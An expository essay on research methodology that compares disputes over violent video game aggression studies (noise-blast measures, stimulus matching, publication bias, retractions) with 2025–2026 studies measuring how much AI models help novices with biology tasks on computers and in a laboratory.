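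The usual argument for the task's validity, that aggressive people choose louder blasts, also has a gap, because two behaviours can share a cause without being alike. The psychologists Tedeschi and Quigley objected that heat makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, yet drinking and judging harshly are different behaviours. A measure can still be useful, though, if it merely predicts the outcome.

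However, a score that predicts which people are aggressive may still mislead researchers about what makes them aggressive. An oral thermometer is a good guide to who has a fever, but drinking hot tea raises the reading without causing one. Similarly, a violent game could raise the noise score by making players competitive for ten minutes, without making them more likely to hit someone. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that things that change the score also change aggression elsewhere.

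### Whether the games differ only in violence

Even with a perfect measure of aggression, it could be hard to tell whether a game's violence caused the result. Random assignment makes the players in the two groups similar, but the games can still differ in other ways. If the violent game is also faster, harder or more competitive, any of those differences could explain the result.

Researchers often try to rule this out with a pilot test, in which a small group rates both games. If the ratings of, for example, difficulty don't differ significantly, the researchers conclude that the games are matched. *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2017) points out that this reasoning rewards small samples, since a test with very few people will almost never find a significant difference.

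They recommend the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. One of their examples compares a true difference of zero with a true difference of 0.43 standard deviations, which is the effect of violent games on aggressive behaviour that Anderson's team had estimated in 2010. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.) If 40 people are divided between two games and the groups' averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations, that result is 1.6 times as probable if the true difference is zero as if it is 0.43. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour zero by 1.6 to 1, which is too weak to settle the question. With 200 people, the same observed difference would favour zero by 12 to 1.

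When Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed several pilot tests, they found little evidence that the games were matched. In one test, 20 people had compared a shooting game with a motocross racing game on 14 qualities. The original researchers found no significant differences using a very strict threshold, and judged the games relatively well matched. But the ratings favoured a difference in difficulty by 3.6 to 1, and one in how competent players felt by about 2 to 1. The researchers later found more aggression after the shooting game, but this might have come from the game's difficulty rather than its violence. The reanalysis also found that pilot tests by sceptics gave only weak evidence of matching or evidence against it.

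Sceptics had made the same mistake with their main results, treating the lack of a significant effect as evidence that violence had none. Some of these results were good evidence of no effect. Three experiments by Przybylski and colleagues on hostile feelings favoured no effect over the effect that Anderson's team had estimated, by at least 41 to 1. But in the experiment with the grenade launcher and the toy gun, average volume differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Although this difference narrowly missed significance, it favoured the estimated effect over no effect by 4.8 to 1.

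Even with a better statistical method, the result still depends on how aggression is scored. In that experiment, the data favoured the estimated effect by 280 to 1 when scored by the number of loud blasts, but favoured no effect by 1,400 to 1 when scored by the number of quiet blasts.

Hilgard and colleagues suggest modifying a single game so that only the violence changes, as in the version with the toy gun. This is much more convincing than comparing a shooting game with a racing game, but home-made versions may lack the polish of commercial games. How closely the games need to match depends on the claim. Parents who want to know whether a particular commercial game makes children aggressive are asking about the whole game, including its speed and difficulty, while a legislator who wants to restrict violent content needs to know the effect of the violence alone.

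### Questions to ask of any proxy measure

The noise task is a proxy measure, which researchers use in place of an outcome that is rare, slow or unethical to produce. Studies of harm from AI models also need proxies. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel makes people more willing to commit violence. They have volunteers discuss a real quarrel with either this chatbot or a neutral one, then rate from 1 to 10 how much the other person in the quarrel deserves to suffer. The dispute over noise blasts suggests four questions about such a study.

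1. What is the score computed from? These ratings record an opinion about what someone deserves, which is different from willingness to hurt them. Similarly, a benchmark of biology questions records answers to questions, not success in a laboratory.
2. Did the researchers fix the score in advance? The average rating could fall while the number of people who choose 10 rises, just as with the blasts. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing between these scores afterwards, but it can't make a poor score valid.
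3. Does the score predict the outcome? It would help to know whether people who give high ratings later threaten or attack anyone, and whether conversations that lower the ratings also make such acts less common. The second is harder to establish, but it matters more for deciding whether to change the chatbot.
4. Does the comparison isolate the suspected cause? The chatbot that takes sides might also write longer and warmer replies, or keep people talking about the quarrel for twice as long.

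Isolating the cause is probably harder with chatbots than with games. A programmer can replace a grenade launcher with a toy gun and leave the rest of the game unchanged, but an instruction to take the user's side may change everything else the model writes. Users also help shape the conversation, so two people who talk to the same chatbot may receive very different treatments. Researchers can save the conversations and check how they differed, or claim only that the chatbot as a whole caused the effect, without saying which feature did.

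## What uplift studies of AI models measure

Two studies published in 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with biology. Their results appear to conflict, probably largely because they measured different things. In one, novices answered hard questions on a computer, and those with models were far more accurate. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those with models were no more likely to complete the main tasks. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference.

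### Answering questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on questions from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The questions covered tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures, interpreting DNA sequences and programming laboratory robots. Participants had 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

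Over two months, ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, did the 206 written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks and one long virology problem, usually one task each. The team randomly assigned each person in this group to work with or without models.

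Everyone could search the web, but people working without models had to avoid AI summaries in search results. People working with models could choose among several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants knew whether they had a model. The researchers who collected the data saw no results until the end, and had the correct answers only for two public benchmarks. The study platform logged the use of its own models, but could not detect chatbot use elsewhere.

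Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, or 3.6 times the original. From the same starting point, the interval corresponds to 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy. The effect is still large, but by this estimate novices with models were wrong more than 80% of the time.

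On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other benchmarks with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

Models made no clear difference on the long virology problem, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. For this task, the team gave everyone the published paper that explained the method. Models may therefore have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a good librarian could also do. This is weak evidence, though, because only about 15 people attempted the problem and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions.

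A bigger weakness is that only ten people did the written questions. Asking them more questions makes the estimate more precise for those ten, but gives little information about how much novices vary. Most of the ten were paid staff, and some participants in the study already had experience testing or prompting models. Alternating between tasks with and without a model also lets knowledge carry over. Someone who learned a principle from a model in one task could use it without the model in the next, which would make the models look less helpful than they were.

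### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people around Boston through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events. Participants could have at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. The team held 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for completing the study.

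All participants had four hours of training in using models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, who could read discussion forums but not post questions. The other group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including two released during the trial. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

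The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring liquids accurately and a later task in measuring RNA. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

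Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before testing.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit organization that ran the trial, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the uncertainty is large for most of them:

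| Task | Internet and models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

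The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only when the team left out people who had not followed the study plan. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who dropped out. In that analysis, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded and 42 of 76 without (p = .059). A per-protocol analysis counts only people who followed the plan, which here meant attending at least 35 sessions. This excluded 25 people, four of whom had succeeded. Among the remaining 128, 51 of 64 people with models succeeded and 40 of 64 without (p = .025).

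The per-protocol figures may be a better guide to what a determined person could do. But some people may have dropped out because their work was going badly, which could depend on whether they had a model, so the people who remained in the two groups may no longer be comparable. Almost equal numbers left each group, which is reassuring, but the intention-to-treat result is still the safer basis for saying that models caused a difference. Both p-values are one-sided, meaning that the team tested only for a benefit. The more common two-sided test would have roughly doubled them.

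Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among people without them. The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin flips. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so a few able people can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical analysis of how far each person progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

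### What the laboratory trial can rule out

As in the experiments on games, the lack of a significant difference does not by itself show that models had no effect. For the core tasks, the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the actual rates, they calculated that if models had nearly doubled novices' success rate, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

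By a standard calculation, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise. Even large studies can fall well short of this once researchers divide the participants into groups. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release model with 527 teams of non-experts. The test covered four kinds of weapon and three experimental conditions, so each group had about 44 teams on average.

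After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Such an interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions of the analysis hold. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The probability that models help at all on a typical task was about 86%. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped these novices a little and may have doubled their success, but are very unlikely to have quadrupled it.

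Even that was less than most experts had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a companion survey in which experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem, because its task was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten staff members with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and five could use only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it completed the work at the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, or three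 and two if success also required a chemical test to confirm the protein. With only ten people, none of these differences means much, and experts had helped anyone who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend testing people on a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because a trial cannot detect uplift if most people succeed anyway. The Boston trial shows the risk of this advice, since most people who have a model may fail such a hard task too.

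Developers sometimes draw firm conclusions from weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" after a trial in which novices wrote plans using one of two models. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and it compared the models only with each other.

### Why better answers did not bring success in the laboratory

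The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises partly because the first is an odds ratio and the second a risk ratio, and partly because the scope for improvement differs. If 55% of people succeed without a model, help from one can raise the success rate at most 1.8-fold, whereas a 5% success rate could rise 20-fold. Expressed as an odds ratio, the 1.25-fold improvement in growing cells becomes about 1.8. That is still much less than 4.16, so much of the difference remains unexplained.

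Tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words, is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't neatly fit the results for individual tasks. In its favor, Zhang's participants needed no such skill, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they wanted to see how to do things. But models helped most clearly with growing cells, which requires careful handling and judging whether the cells are healthy, and more than half the novices without a model managed it too. People with models did worse only at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials beforehand, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

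Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe an analysis by the research organizations SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue, drawing on long experience of laboratory work, that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Many novices succeeded at growing cells, which supports this argument, but only 9 of the 153 completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

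Researchers could isolate hands-on skill by asking novices to write instructions, some with a model and some without, and having an experienced technician follow them without correcting anything. If the instructions written with a model worked much more often, the model's advice was good and the novices' handling was the obstacle. A robot could replace the technician. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, wrote and ran a procedure that a robot used to assemble DNA successfully.

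Novices may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert might notice and question. In Zhang's study, 83% of participants with models tried to check what the models told them, yet models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one molecular biology benchmark, models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. Researchers could test how much undetected errors matter in the laboratory by giving some novices a reviewer who only points out errors in the model's advice.

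Poor prompting is another possibility. In the Boston trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used models more did no better at growing cells, but this doesn't rule out poor prompting, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. A trial could test this better by randomly assigning some novices to much longer training, or by having a skilled user put their problems to the model for them.

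The experts who write benchmark questions have already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter. Researchers could give a model the same problems in novices' words and in an expert's, and have other experts mark the answers without knowing which wording produced them. If the model did well only with the expert's wording, its benchmark scores would be weak evidence of how much it helps novices.

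Several of these explanations could be true at once. Both studies used novices, so inexperience alone cannot explain why one group gained so much more than the other. It may explain why Zhang's participants did worse than the models. A trial could separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of laboratory skill by varying who consults the model (a novice or an expert) and who does the laboratory work (a novice or a technician).

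### Newer models and more skilled users

The answer affects how quickly these results go out of date. By December 2026 the models in both studies were about 18 months old. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Boston trial, writes for the evaluation organization METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while it was under way. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one of their examples, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, and a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Newer models may help novices much more if bad advice was the main obstacle, but better advice will make less difference if the main obstacle was handling.

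No comparable laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared between February and December 2026, although Reflection reports that its own trials are at an early stage. The success rate without models should stay accurate for longer than the measured effect of having one, because it doesn't depend on which models exist. Righetti notes that people had disagreed widely about how capable novices were, so the 6.6% figure is useful in itself. Researchers planning a new trial can use it to choose a suitable sample size or an easier task.

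There also seems to be no laboratory trial with experts. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect specialists mainly to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has properly tested them in a laboratory. Righetti wants trials with experts but expects them to be harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. The results could matter more than those for novices, because a small improvement may be enough for someone already close to succeeding.

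Even for novices, the Boston trial may understate how much models can help outside it, because people may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use a model well, and other developers can build tools around the model. The trial may also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the team supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants treat each one separately. The trial's results are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift.

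In cybersecurity, the gap between answering questions and doing the task is probably narrower, because both take place on a computer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a study of novices who entered security competitions with AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. The agents made it easier for novices to get started. But the study was about education, and learning is a poor measure of uplift when an agent does most of the task. The user may learn almost nothing and still break into a system. Researchers therefore need to score what the person and the agent accomplish together.

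### How the studies compare with the noise blasts

The main doubt about the noise task was whether a loud blast counted as aggression. Uplift studies are much less open to this kind of doubt because they measure performance directly. Hong's team counted living cells and checked DNA sequences in the laboratory, so nobody had to guess what participants intended. Zhang's benchmark scores are further from the outcome of interest, and both studies used safer tasks as proxies for the ones that cause concern.

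Researchers can also choose among scores in uplift studies, as they could with the noise blasts. In the Boston trial, the core success rate was slightly lower with models, but the pooled estimate was 1.42 and participants with models had an advantage at 21 of 22 steps. Hong and colleagues had named the core success rate as their main outcome in advance, so readers know which result the trial was designed to test. They later changed the statistical test and lowered the standard for producing a virus, but did both before they knew who was in which group. Zhang and colleagues describe no preregistration, but their main result is unlikely to depend on a convenient choice of score, because novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

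It is less clear whether the scores predict what happens elsewhere. A benchmark might correctly identify the most knowledgeable people and still exaggerate how much a model helps a novice. Researchers can check whether models that raise benchmark scores also raise success in the laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large laboratory studies to find out where models help, then building benchmarks around those points. But nobody can ethically test whether success with harmless materials predicts success in an attack, and research on aggression has the same limitation.

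Isolating the cause is easier than it was with games. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know what the whole model does, so researchers don't have to separate one feature from the rest. Random assignment then rules out most other causes, although there is no placebo for a chatbot, and participants who know they don't have a chatbot may get discouraged or try harder. The choice of comparison matters more. In both studies, the comparison group used an internet from which the researchers had removed AI as far as they could, so the results measure what AI models add as a group, not what one more model adds.

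## Publication bias and flexible analysis in research on violent games

A meta-analysis can pool only the results that researchers report. Publication bias is the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others, and it can distort an average even if every published study was done honestly. Flexible analysis, the freedom to choose measures, exclusions or tests after seeing the data, makes the distortion worse. Since 2010, much of the argument about violent games has been over how much these two problems inflate the published effect.

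### How an effect of .02 can look like .17

Suppose violent games have a tiny true effect on aggression, a correlation of .02, and 200 teams each test it on 100 people. Chance will spread most of their estimates between about −.18 and .22. An estimate has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant, so only about eight teams will get a significant result in the expected direction. Those eight estimates will average .24. The average of all 200 is .02, but if journals publish the eight along with one in ten of the others, the published estimates will average .08.

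Now suppose each team measures aggression in five ways and reports whichever measure gives a significant result. If the five measures vary independently, about 38 teams will get at least one significant result. If one in ten of the remaining teams also publishes, the published average rises to about .17. No team has invented data, and each may sincerely believe it reported the most sensitive measure. Real measures overlap, which would reduce the inflation, but researchers can also vary whom they exclude and which tests they run.

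Researchers can choose among measures of gaming as well as measures of aggression. Przybylski and Weinstein describe three papers that used the same survey of young people in Singapore. In the first, the researchers combined three questions, one of which was reverse-scored and asked how often players help each other, into one score for violent gaming. In the second, they used four questions, two of them new, and calculated separate scores for violent and nonviolent content. In the third, they again calculated a single score, this time from four questions, but did not say which four. Any of these scores might be reasonable, but a reader cannot tell how many others the researchers tried.

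Selective publication distorts the results of large studies less. If each of the 200 teams had tested 1,000 people, an estimate of about .06 would have been significant, and the significant estimates would have averaged .08 instead of .24. Selective publication therefore tends to produce a detectable pattern in which small published studies report larger effects than large ones.

### Looking for the missing studies

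A funnel plot is a graph used to detect publication bias. Each study is a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones scatter widely below, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one of the lower corners will be empty. An empty corner is evidence of publication bias only if large and small studies estimate much the same effect. If small experiments used gorier games or more sensitive measures, the plot would be lopsided even if journals had published everything.

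Trim-and-fill uses the same graph to correct the average. It removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, recalculates the centre, then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the most extreme results in the unwelcome direction. In the example of the 200 teams, most of the unpublished estimates were close to zero, so trim-and-fill would probably remove only part of the bias.

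P-curve uses only the distribution of significant p-values. If there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly, so only a fifth of them fall below .01. If there is an effect and the studies have an 80% chance of detecting it, about three-quarters do. Researchers can estimate the effect by finding the size that best fits the observed distribution, so they don't need to know how many studies are missing. This assumes that all significant results were equally likely to be published, whatever their exact p-values. Flexible analysis tends to produce p-values just under .05, which can make p-curve underestimate the effect. If true effects vary a lot between studies, p-curve can overestimate their average, because studies of larger effects are more likely to be significant.

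### The dispute over the average experiment

The meta-analysis at the centre of the dispute is *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by Anderson and colleagues. They pooled 381 estimates from studies with 130,296 participants in total. For aggressive behaviour in experiments, the average correlation was about .21. They concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that violent games are a cause of aggression. They also reported "little evidence of selection (publication) bias", based partly on a trim-and-fill analysis.

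Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated evidence for short-term effects of violent games on affect and behavior*, reanalysed the same data with a wider range of methods. In the experiments on aggressive behaviour, larger samples went with smaller effects, making the funnel plot lopsided, and an unusual number of p-values fell between .01 and .05. A real effect could also produce many p-values in that range. About 21% of results should fall there if studies have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, compared with 4% if there is no effect. The lopsided funnel plot makes bias a more convincing explanation. Correcting for bias with trim-and-fill lowered the estimate only from .21 to .18, while p-curve lowered it to .08. Considering all their methods, Hilgard and colleagues judged that the effect was at most .15 and might be as small as .02.

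Anderson's team rated some experiments as methodologically better than others and reported that the better ones found larger effects. Hilgard and colleagues found that the higher-rated experiments showed stronger signs of bias, and that their effects were no larger after correction. Nearly all the nonsignificant results had failed the quality criteria. Good experiments may happen to find significant effects more often, or the results may have influenced whoever applied the criteria, perhaps unconsciously. A meta-analyst can avoid this influence by having someone rate the methods without seeing the findings.

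Whether the original experiments could detect the effect also depends on its size. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .21 with a one-sided test for increased aggression. For a correlation of .08, it needs about 960. About four-fifths of the experiments that Anderson's team rated best had fewer than 140 participants. If the lower estimate is right, most of these experiments had little chance of detecting the effect, and those that detected it must have overestimated it.

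Hilgard's team judged the correlations in cross-sectional surveys to be largely free of publication bias, but there were too few longitudinal studies to tell whether their results were biased. Publication bias therefore doesn't explain why surveys find that players of violent games are more aggressive. However, something else may still cause both the aggression and the playing of violent games.

In their 2017 reply, *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson accepted that selective publishing had harmed knowledge of the subject. They removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies, and tried a newer version of trim-and-fill and a model that assumed particular probabilities of publication for null results. They judged the overstatement to be modest because most corrected estimates stayed fairly close to the original.

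Hilgard objected that these methods correct too little for bias. Trim-and-fill often leaves bias behind, the five most precise studies may be a biased selection, and a model with assumed chances of publication is reliable only if those assumptions are right. These are strong objections, and an average of .21 for experiments now looks too high. But they don't establish that the true figure is near .02, because p-curve can overcorrect. The original experiments can't settle the question, because every correction depends on a guess about unseen studies.

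New experiments can avoid the guesswork if they are large enough and researchers publish them whatever they find. In *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 275 male students to one of four versions of a shooting game, which was violent or less violent and hard or easy. The researchers' accomplice then provoked each student, who could retaliate. The researchers found no effect of violence or difficulty on how aggressively the students behaved. By a standard two-sided calculation, an experiment of this size has about a 94% chance of detecting a correlation of .21, but only about a 26% chance of detecting one of .08. The result is therefore strong evidence against Anderson's estimate of .21 but very weak evidence against the estimate of .08.

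### Whether the meta-analyses really conflict

The epidemiologists Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued in 2019 that the results of the two camps' meta-analyses are more alike than the dispute between the camps suggests. They estimated what share of studies had a true effect above a chosen threshold, where a study's true effect is what it would have found with an unlimited number of participants. An average doesn't show this share. An average of .14, for example, could mean that the true effect is .14 in every study, or that it is zero in half of them and .28 in the other half. To estimate how much true effects vary, Mathur and VanderWeele took the variation between published results and subtracted the part that chance would produce.

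After correcting Anderson's data for publication bias, Mathur and VanderWeele obtained an average effect of .14. They estimated that practically all the true effects were above zero, 76% were above .10 and 10% were above .20. Ferguson's meta-analysis of 101 studies of children and adolescents had found a lower average for aggression, .06. Mathur and VanderWeele argued that, once the spread of effects is taken into account, both sides' data indicate that violent games nearly always go with slightly more aggression and seldom with much more. The two sides had disagreed partly about whether to call this an effect.

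In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, Aaron Drummond and James Sauer objected that this reading treats the original analyses as equally sound. They also doubted that very small effects have practical importance, and noted that studies of psychic phenomena report effects of similar size. Mathur replied that psychic powers are much less plausible to begin with, so the same result should persuade us less of them. This answers the comparison with psychic research, but part of the objection stands. The share of effects above zero measures how consistent the results are but not why, so if the same flaw inflates every study's estimate, all the estimates can be above zero even if games have no effect.

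Meta-analysts must also choose which studies to include. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, sceptics tried to reproduce the meta-analysis behind the association's 2015 statement, which linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. They found this difficult because the task force had included some studies that did not seem to contain relevant data and omitted many that did. One safeguard is to preregister the meta-analysis itself, as Drummond and colleagues did before pooling the longitudinal studies.

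### Retracted studies

Publication bias and flexible analysis can produce misleading results from accurate data, but some published data on violent media were unreliable. In 2012 Jodi Whitaker and Brad Bushman published an experiment in which students played a video game and then fired a replica pistol at a mannequin. Those who had played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller hit the head far more often. Unlike most studies in this field, the experiment tested ability rather than aggression, and it seemed to show that games could train people to shoot.

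Two sceptics, Patrick Markey and Malte Elson, noticed irregularities in some of the variables and reported them to Ohio State University. The original records were no longer available, so nobody could check the values. A university committee recommended retraction, and the journal Communication Research retracted the paper in 2017. The retraction means the paper no longer counts as evidence for its claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

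Hilgard raised concerns about a series of papers by Qian Zhang, a psychologist at Southwest University in China, on violent games, films and cartoons. Among other problems, some reported test results did not fit the averages and standard deviations printed with them. The journal Youth & Society retracted work by Zhang. The university concluded that Zhang was weak in statistics and research methods but that there was not enough evidence of fraud.

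These papers appeared after 2010, so they cannot have affected Anderson's meta-analysis. They could have distorted later ones, especially because some of Zhang's samples included thousands of people. In a meta-analysis that weights studies by size, one unreliable study of 3,000 people counts for more than 20 sound studies of 100 people each. Methods for detecting publication bias would not help much, because they are designed to detect missing studies and rely on the published data being sound.

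An effect can also be implausibly large even when nobody has found an error in the data. Hilgard ran an experiment with a deliberately obvious manipulation to estimate the largest plausible effect on a measure of aggressive thinking. The effect was smaller than the one Hasan, Bushman and others had reported in 2013 for the indirect influence of violent games. Bushman's side replied that the participants and methods differed, and that effects in the earlier study had built up over several days. In *Still too good to be true*, Hilgard (2022) argued that these differences probably could not account for the gap. An implausibly large effect is a good reason to repeat a study before relying on it, but it is not evidence of misconduct, since chance and selective reporting can also produce one.

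### A null result and its reanalysis

Przybylski and Weinstein tried to prevent most of these problems in their survey of 1,004 British teenagers. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan and agreed in principle to publish before they collected the data. They could not hide an unwelcome result or switch to a better-looking measure unnoticed. Each teenager named up to three games and estimated the time spent on each. A coder who did not know the study's purpose checked whether each game's official European rating included a violence label. They measured exposure as the time spent on games with that label.

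The main analysis gave a correlation of .01 between violent gaming and carers' reports of aggressive behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from −.08 to .10. The interval excludes the .21 that earlier surveys had suggested. Using age ratings or the American rating system instead made no important difference.

The study also found that teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games had carers who reported more aggression, with a correlation of .25. The question was about gaming in general, not violent games, and Przybylski and Weinstein had included it only as a check. They say they might have made this result the centre of the paper if they had not preregistered the study and had wanted to publish something positive.

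*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyzes the same data and draws the opposite conclusion. It criticizes the measures of aggression and exposure, and the use of statistical controls. With more detailed coding of the games' violence and fewer controls, it finds the usual association between violent games and aggression. The reanalysis closely follows Miles-Novelo's 2022 dissertation, *Media effects research*, whose advisers included Anderson.

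The most important criticism concerns the controls. Before testing for an effect of games, Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were. If violent games make people generally more aggressive, this adjustment removes part of the effect, a mistake known as overcontrol. Comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged would similarly make smoking look fairly safe. But if aggressive teenagers prefer violent games, leaving out the adjustment would make harmless games look harmful. Researchers cannot tell which of these is happening from a survey that measures everything at once.

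The unadjusted correlation between violent gaming and carers' reports was .078, so even if the critics are entirely right about the controls, the original measures give an association well below .21. The new coding may raise it. There is a good case for finer coding, since the label for violence covered about two-thirds of the games that teenagers named and did not distinguish mild from extreme violence. However, Przybylski and Weinstein had already graded violent games by age rating and still found no association after adjusting for general aggression.

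The critics also have a point about the outcome measure, because only one of the five questions carers answered about conduct problems was about fighting or bullying. The others covered temper, obedience, lying and stealing, which are not aggression unless they involve an intention to harm someone. But the carers' answers correlated at .62 with the teenagers' own reports of physical aggression, so the scale does seem to capture a good deal of it.

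The reanalysis has a weakness too, because the researchers knew the original result before they chose their corrections. Miles-Novelo writes that most failures to find an effect come from one small group of researchers and that poor methods may be responsible. Sceptics could say much the same about the researchers who keep finding an effect. Knowing who did an analysis is a reason to check it carefully, which the public data make possible, but it can't show which analysis is right.

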